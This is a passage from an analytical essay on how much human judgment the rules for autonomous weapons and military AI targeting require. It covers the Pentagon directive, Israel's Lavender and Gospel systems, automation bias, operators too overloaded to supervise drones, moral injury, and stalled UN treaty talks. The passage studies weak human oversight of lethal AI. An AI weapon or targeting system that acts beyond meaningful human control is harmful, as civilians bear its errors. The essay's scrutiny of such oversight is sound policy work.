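In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the Army's Command and General Staff School, read the directive as letting commanders choose the appropriate level. On their reading, nobody has to control the weapon manually as long as people keep the authority to set the parameters of its use. The commander in the example would have exercised judgment by setting the drone's area and target type, even if nobody ever looked at the truck. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025) reads the directive more strictly, as requiring people to stay in or on the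 loop for now but leaving room for other arrangements later. The looser reading seems to fit the phrase better, because the drafters could easily have written that a person must approve or watch every attack.

The directive does contain firmer requirements. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that those who authorise or operate the weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Ringquist and Thompson add regular training for operators and realistic testing. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) says the procedures also ensure that the weapons have geographical limits, allow a person to end their use, and can withstand enemy attempts to manipulate them. These rules make it easier for a person to make a good judgment before an attack or to stop a weapon that is going wrong, but they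 do not make anyone consider how an attack feels.

Gallego was writing because the directive was about to change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the directive previously had no fixed revision schedule. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the annual review is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. Gallego feared that a rushed update could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment, and he asked how the Pentagon would prevent attacks on friendly troops and civilians. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complained that nobody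 could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The deadline passed on 3 September, so a newer text may have replaced the 2023 one.

Congress may write the phrase into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would require the department to ensure that its personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would make it harder for a future administration to delete the phrase, but it would not clarify what the phrase requires.

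The Pentagon's doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, revised in April 2026, is less public but may matter more. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says the doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop who initiates actions. For the future, it describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and it adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The two statements are compatible if the official meant the present and the doctrine means the future. But if the operator who now approves targets only monitored the AI's actions, her hesitation would no longer stop an attack.

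### Approving whatever the machine proposes

Keeping a person in the loop achieves little if she approves everything. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Ringquist and Thompson cite research suggesting that people trust computer advice too much, and they think time pressure and too much data may make this worse. They do not describe the design or results of any experiment, so their article does not show how strong the bias is among soldiers who choose targets.

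Ringquist and Thompson's main example is Israel's war in Gaza, where the army used a system called Lavender to list suspected militants and another called Gospel to mark buildings. Both are decision aids, which Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) warns against confusing with weapons that carry out attacks on their own. Ringquist and Thompson write that by late 2023 the army was treating the output as a recommendation to kill within twenty seconds or less. The list held an estimated 37,000 people, the process reputedly had a ten percent error rate, and the main factor for or against a recommendation was whether the person was male. All of this is second-hand, and some of it comes from unnamed intelligence officers. Ringquist and Thompson also caution that critics often overgeneralise, since humans still made the final decisions.

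If the figures are roughly right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Twenty seconds for each of the 37,000 names comes to about 206 hours. Herbert thought that ten more minutes would have shown the captain of the *Dubuque* most of the truth about the refugees' boat. Ten minutes for each name would come to about 6,200 hours, or 62 hours each for a hundred officers, which an army at war could easily manage. So the shortage of time was at least partly a choice. But more time would not help an officer who checks only whether a suspect is male, and nobody can find out a week ahead who else will be in the house when the bomb falls.

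The pressure also exists outside Israel. Ringquist and Thompson mention a goal, set in 2025, of making 1,000 decisions an hour to select or dismiss targets. One person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. If a team of twenty divided the decisions, each member would have 72 seconds per decision, which might be enough for an obvious case.

A simple formula shows how much inattention can cost. Let *e* be the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, *a* the share of recommendations that the operator really examines, and *c* the share of errors she catches when she does examine them. The share of all recommendations that are wrong and get through is

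*e* × (1 − *a* × *c*).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommended attacks are wrong, and an operator catches 60% of the errors she examines. If she examines every recommendation, 40 wrong attacks get through. If she examines only one in five and approves the rest unchecked, 88 get through, so she makes very little difference even though her name is on every approval.

The same formula also partly supports the other side. If the machine improves until only 10 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the operator grows so complacent that she examines one in ten, about nine wrong attacks get through. That is far fewer than with a poor machine and a diligent operator. But a machine with good rules will mostly have eliminated the errors that rules can catch, so many of the remaining errors are likely to be cases like the girl with the goats, which the gut check was supposed to catch.

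People sometimes refuse to believe a computer, as Petrov did. But Soviet officers had long experience with faulty equipment, and an operator whose software has been right for months doesn't have that reason to doubt it.

An army could measure the problem fairly easily by slipping made-up targets into the queue during exercises and counting how many its operators approve. Some should be plain mistakes, such as a truck full of pipes. Others should be lawful targets that a decent person would hesitate to attack, because an operator might be good at catching mistakes but have stopped looking for these.

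### Losing the habit of judgment

Automation bias is a failure to use one's judgment on a given day. Ringquist and Thompson are more worried that officers who rely on machines will end up with less judgment to use. They call this moral deskilling, and their argument starts from Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts:

1. People acquire practical wisdom by deliberating about particular cases, over and over.
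2. An officer who uses a decision aid under time pressure will often defer to it.
3. Deferring is also a habit, and it shapes character as much as deliberating does.
4. So an officer who regularly defers will gradually lose practical wisdom, even if the machine's advice is better than his own judgment would have been.

This argument gets stronger as the machine improves, because a good machine gives officers fewer reasons to think for themselves. Most other complaints about military AI concern its mistakes, which better engineering could fix. The argument also applies to every arrangement that leaves the gut check to a person. The commander who judges the valley so well the evening before presumably learned to do so by making smaller decisions himself. If machines make those decisions for today's lieutenants, there may be nobody with his judgment in twenty years.

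The claim is plausible, but Ringquist and Thompson offer no measurements. They use Gaza only to show that armies have sped up their decisions, and say that moral deskilling among the leaders involved is beyond their scope. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow two groups of officers, one with the decision aid and one without, and then give both groups hard cases to judge unaided.

There are also reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The first premise assumes that soldiers improve with practice, which is doubtful when they get such poor feedback on their moral judgments. The platoon sergeant lost his unease about false weights even though no computer was involved. Machines could also have the opposite effect. Alexander quotes Christian Brose, who argues in *The Kill Chain* that intelligent machines could take over technical tasks and leave people more time to concentrate on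 the ethics of war. That depends on whether armies spend the extra time on ethics or on more targets.

Ringquist and Thompson do not want to ban decision aids, and they concede that an officer who routinely ignored a useful tool would lack prudence. They propose training officers to plan both with and without AI, and specifically to avoid overreliance on it. This seems sensible even if one doubts their theory, since an enemy may well disable the machines. The results of the short ethics course in Iraq, despite their weaknesses, give some hope that deliberate training can change how soldiers behave.

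### Supervised weapons

In his master's thesis at the Army's staff college, *Ethical Considerations for the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), Air Force Major Curtis Michael used the ethical triangle to assess three courses of action with different levels of autonomy. Kem, who devised the triangle, chaired his thesis committee. Michael concluded that the US military is justified in using human-on-the-loop weapons, which a person supervises. At the time, he understood Pentagon policy to limit weapons without a supervisor to non-lethal force, such as some forms of electronic attack on equipment.

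The triangle has no gut check, so a weapon can pass it without anyone asking how an attack feels. A person supervising the weapon might still make one, but only if she has time. Michael quotes the Pentagon's definition of a supervised weapon as one whose operator can step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". His examples already in service are the Phalanx gun and C-RAM, which defends against rockets, artillery and mortars. Their supervisors have only seconds to act, but they have little to feel uneasy about when the target is an incoming shell. The main exception is a friendly aircraft that the weapon has mistaken for a threat.

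Supervising drones that hunt trucks is much harder. A designer could help by making each drone wait twenty seconds before firing, so that the supervisor can look at the target properly. If each drone finds a target every five minutes, fifteen drones would take up all of her time. In practice she could manage fewer, because targets don't arrive at even intervals and nobody can concentrate without a break. If a commander gives her thirty drones, there is still officially a human on the loop, but about half of the attacks will go ahead before she has looked at the target.

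So the strength of Michael's conclusion depends on how well people supervise the weapon. It is easiest to accept for defensive guns, where a gut check is least needed.

### Feeling responsible for what the weapon did

The supervisor may also suffer for attacks she failed to stop. Alexander, a Navy officer, argues that soldiers who work with autonomous weapons could suffer moral injury, which is damage to the conscience from committing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. Its typical signs are guilt and shame, and it differs from post-traumatic stress disorder, which is mainly about fear.

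Alexander calls his article a theoretical exploration. One of its three sources is the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who thought that a person and a tool act as a single unit. A Marine cannot control a bullet once it leaves the rifle, yet he feels responsible for where it lands. A company commander can likewise feel responsible for what his Marines do out of his sight.

Alexander also cites research on bomb-disposal crews in Iraq and Afghanistan, who named their robots, sometimes held something like funerals for them, and in rare cases risked their lives to protect them. This shows how attached soldiers can become to a machine, but not that they would feel guilty about what it did. It is also easier to become attached to a robot that protects its crew from bombs than to one that shoots people.

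His third source is the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame the driver, but we would think something was wrong with him if he felt no worse than a bystander. Alexander expects the operator of an autonomous weapon to be in the same position as the driver when the weapon kills someone it should not have. This is his best argument, because it relies on the ordinary fact that people feel terrible about harm they were involved in and needs no theory about people and machines merging.

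Alexander's only data are about drone crews. One study he cites found no significant difference in mental-health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, and another review reported more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. Distance from the battlefield therefore seems to protect people less than one might expect. But these studies counted diagnoses such as depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, and Alexander himself insists that moral injury is different from these. Drone crews also take part in every step of an attack, so the studies can't show how it feels to watch a weapon choose its own target.

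Scharre has suggested the opposite, that if autonomous weapons bore the burden of killing, fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury. Alexander reports that other writers consider this a moral reason to deploy the weapons. Their prediction is no better supported by data than Alexander's. Both could be right about different people, since the supervisor who saw the truck and was two seconds too late may suffer moral injury, while a commander who sends out a hundred weapons and never sees the results may not.

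A supervisor could well suffer both moral deskilling, which is a loss of moral judgment, and moral injury, which is an excess of guilt. Months of watching a reliable weapon could dull her sense that something is about to go wrong, but she could still be horrified when it does. She would then feel guilty about an attack that her gut check had not warned her of. An army that puts her on the loop mainly so that someone can answer for mistakes would make both more likely.

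### Judgment made in advance

Many of these problems come from asking people to judge in a hurry. The operational case for autonomous weapons is that experienced people can judge beforehand and set the mission's limits accordingly. Filler argues along these lines, and so does Burri with his conscientious officer. Ringquist and Thompson read the directive as allowing this.

There are good reasons to have the commander make the gut check the evening before. He is calmer then than a soldier who has just lost a friend, and the surveys in Iraq suggest that anger and combat affect how soldiers treat civilians. He can consult people who know the valley. His judgment also doesn't depend on a radio link, which an enemy can jam just when an operator wants to stop the attack.

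Some limits can do better than an operator would. Suppose the commander allows the drone to attack only trucks that its sensors have detected launching a rocket in the last ten minutes. The farmer with the irrigation pipes is then safe, and his safety no longer depends on a tired operator spotting the difference in forty seconds. However, the drone also cannot attack launchers that have not yet fired. The commander has all evening to decide whether that trade-off is morally acceptable.

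The commander lacks a particular case to react to. Moral intuition works on what is in front of a person, and a map with a box drawn on it is unlikely to disturb anyone. Before each mission, an army's staff could partly make up for this by running the drone's software on the previous week's footage of the valley and showing the commander everything it would have attacked. He would then see the truck with the pipes, or one like it, and could do something very close to the gut check that the trainers describe. This takes an hour or two, so it suits planned missions far better than emergencies.

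A judgment based on last week's footage still covers only situations that resemble those in the footage. Any judgment made in advance also becomes outdated as people and the fighting move. An officer who limits the drone to two hours over farmland can be fairly confident that the valley won't have changed much since he judged it, but he can't be if he sends the drone over a city for a week. The footage would probably not have included a small girl with two goats and a radio, and if nobody had thought of her, the limits would protect her only by luck.

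This suggests a division of labour. A commander can do most of the gut check beforehand for a short mission over nearly empty ground. As the chance of meeting people rises, more of it has to wait until somebody can see who they are, and the weapon has to operate slowly enough for that person to say no. This would be slower than full autonomy, and in some battles more soldiers would die as a result.

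### Where the UN talks stand

Several treaty proposals would set similar limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has asked for much the same. A ban on unpredictable weapons would rule out those whose behaviour a commander cannot judge in advance, and a ban on targeting people would exclude the targets for which a gut check matters most.

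States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. According to Prompt Media, their group of experts agreed on 4 September 2026 on a final report that lists elements for a possible instrument but does not decide whether it should be legally binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called on the treaty's November 2026 review conference to give negotiators one year to write binding rules.

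The conference instead ended early on 21 November with an agreement to spend two years developing an instrument, and the experts will recommend whether to make it binding. More than 100 states had wanted a treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian and the Associated Press. It says that Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits and that the United States did not support binding rules either. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.

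No treaty on autonomous weapons requires a person to see a target before the weapon fires, and none is likely before 2028. The law of armed conflict still applies to every attack.
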